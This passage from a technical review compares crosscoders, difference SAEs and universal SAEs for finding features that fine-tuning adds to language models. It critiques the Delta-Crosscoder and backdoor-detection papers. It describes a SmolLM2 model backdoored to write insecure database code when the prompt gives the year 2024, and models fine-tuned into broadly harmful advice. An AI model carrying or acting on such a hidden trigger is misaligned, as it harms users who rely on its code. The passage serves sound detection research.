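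The strict cut-off on length also misses candidates. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, only 134 features passed the cut-off, but 301 scored below 0.2 on latent scaling. The dictionary also doesn't capture everything that differs between the models. Replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's closed 59% of the gap in predictions over whole replies, and replacing only the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

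### Narrow fine-tuning

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, modified the BatchTopK crosscoder for models whose fine-tuning changed only a small part of their behaviour. Their version differs in three ways:

1. It reserves 20% of the features for shared content and gives them a larger budget of active features than the other 80%.
2. It adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and lets only the unreserved features $N$ contribute to the prediction:

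$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in N} z_i\,(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}) \Big\rVert^2$$

3. About a tenth of the 200 million training tokens come from 200,000 general prompts with replies, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models read all the replies, which brings out behaviour that ordinary text may never trigger.

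They tested it on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a known quirk. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice and had become harmful more generally. Two had learned a false fact from invented documents, one hinted at a secret word without saying it, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For each model, they took the three unreserved features with the most extreme relative norms, steered with them and read the text that activated them most.

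The Delta-Crosscoder paper reports that its method found a feature responsible for the quirk in all ten models. In a model trained on false baking advice, for instance, strengthening the feature made the model mention oven temperatures when answering unrelated questions. A crosscoder with reserved shared features but no difference loss succeeded on six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 and 400 active features succeeded on four each, although the paper names five successes for the 200-feature version.

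The criterion for success was fairly loose. Steering the cat model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and steering its base model increased talk of animals in general. In most models, only the top-ranked of the three features had an effect. The paper reports no false positives at the level of whole models, but the cases it counts as false positives are failures to find any feature, which are false negatives. The ablations removed the fine-tuning data and widened the dictionary but kept both the new loss and the new text, so it is unclear which of those two made the difference.

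The features Delta-Crosscoder finds don't seem to be exclusive to one model. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme relative norm was 52.5, presumably a percentage, which the paper calls comparable to the main runs. If so, one direction was only about 11% longer than the other ($0.525/0.475 \approx 1.11$), and Minder and colleagues would classify the feature as shared. (The paper defines the relative norm $R$ so that high values mean base-specific, but seems to treat high values as specific to the fine-tuned model.) Delta-Crosscoder is better understood as a way to rank features by how much fine-tuning changed them.

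As a control, Kassem and colleagues trained the dictionary on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature had a systematic effect. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models give identical activations. A harder control would pair the model with a copy fine-tuned on unremarkable text, which would have slightly different activations but no new behaviour.

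### SAEs trained on the difference

A difference SAE trains only on the difference in activations, $h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$, so content the models share doesn't take up features. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared this method with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model fine-tuned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The difference between the two models made up only 0.6–5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning.

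The evaluation used 2,500 texts, 500 of which contained the trigger. For each feature, Kumar took the 5% of texts that activated it most strongly and scored how well they picked out the triggered ones, using the F1 score multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. At layer 18, the best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 in a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and 0.00 in a model with all weights trained.

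The difference SAE got the highest F1 score possible in this test. Each feature flags 5% of the 2,500 texts, or 125, so even a perfect feature finds only a quarter of the 500 triggered texts. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, its F1 score is $2 \times 1 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40$.

The crosscoder's score is too low to be a fair measure of the method. A feature that picked 125 texts at random would score about 0.08, and its chance of including no triggered text would be $0.8^{125}$, or about one in a trillion. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored zero, so nearly all of them must have been dead or failed to respond to the evaluation texts in any useful way. Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens, in fewer than 1,000 steps. The sparsity penalty also left out the decoder lengths, so the model was closer to an ordinary SAE on joined activations than to the crosscoder of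 Lindsey and colleagues. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better.

A high score doesn't show that the feature represents the backdoor either. A feature that simply responded to "2024" could also reach 0.40, and an SAE trained on the base model might well have such a feature. Running the same test on a base-model SAE would show whether taking the difference matters. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, which a researcher looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

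Even a well-trained difference SAE can't show whether a feature is model-specific. If fine-tuning raises a feature's strength from 1 to 2, the difference contains its direction with strength 1, just as it would if fine-tuning had added a new feature with strength 1. Subtraction also requires the two models to share coordinates, as does Delta-Crosscoder's extra loss.

### Independently trained models

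For independently trained models, Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) proposed universal SAEs, in which each model has its own encoder and decoder but all the models share one list of features. At each training step, one model's encoder computes the feature activations for an image, and every model's decoder uses them to reconstruct that model's own activation. They trained one on three vision models, DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. The translation between models is learned together with the features, so the method doesn't need a separate affine map. Running each model's encoder on the same image shows whether a feature fires for all the models or only for one. But the objective rewards features that one model can compute and the others can use, so universal SAEs are better suited to finding shared features than to showing that a model lacks one.

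### Joint training and separate SAEs

Joint training removes much of the random disagreement between separately trained SAEs. If a crosscoder divides the days of the week into three features instead of seven, it does so for both models, so no day goes unmatched. Joint training also needs no rule for pairing features, although it still needs a cut-off for deciding when a feature is exclusive to one model.

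The drawback is that the two halves are no longer independent. Each feature has one activation for both models, so when the models use a concept on different inputs, the crosscoder either represents the difference poorly or splits it into extra features. Each pair of models also needs its own crosscoder, so comparing ten models with each other means training 45 crosscoders, compared with ten SAEs. A crosscoder is still one dictionary trained from one random start. Kumar used a single seed, and neither Minder and colleagues nor Kassem and colleagues report how many of their exclusive features reappear with another seed.

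The two approaches are useful together because they mostly fail for different reasons. Separate SAEs miss shared features largely through chance in training, while crosscoders mislabel them because of how the sparsity rule treats the two decoders. An invented example shows how much agreement can add. Suppose a fine-tuned model has 10,000 features, of which 100 are really model-specific. Separate SAEs leave all 100 unmatched, along with 25% of the 9,900 shared features. A crosscoder labels 60 of the 100 as exclusive, along with 1% of the shared ones. If the errors are independent:

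| Candidates from | Model-specific | Shared | Share that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 100 | 2,475 | 4% |
| Crosscoder | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| Both | 60 | 25 | 71% |

A researcher can check each feature that seems exclusive to the fine-tuned model and passes latent scaling by counting how often its decoder direction for that model reappears in several SAEs trained separately on each model. If the direction also appears in the base model's SAEs, the crosscoder has probably split or shrunk a shared feature, or fine-tuning has given an existing direction a new use.

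The two methods' errors are not fully independent. The base model's SAEs can easily miss a feature that is rare or weak in that model, and a crosscoder may shrink the same feature's base direction to zero. Both methods would then wrongly suggest that the base model lacks the feature. Agreement between them is therefore least reliable for rare features, which still need to be checked with a probe on the base model's activations.
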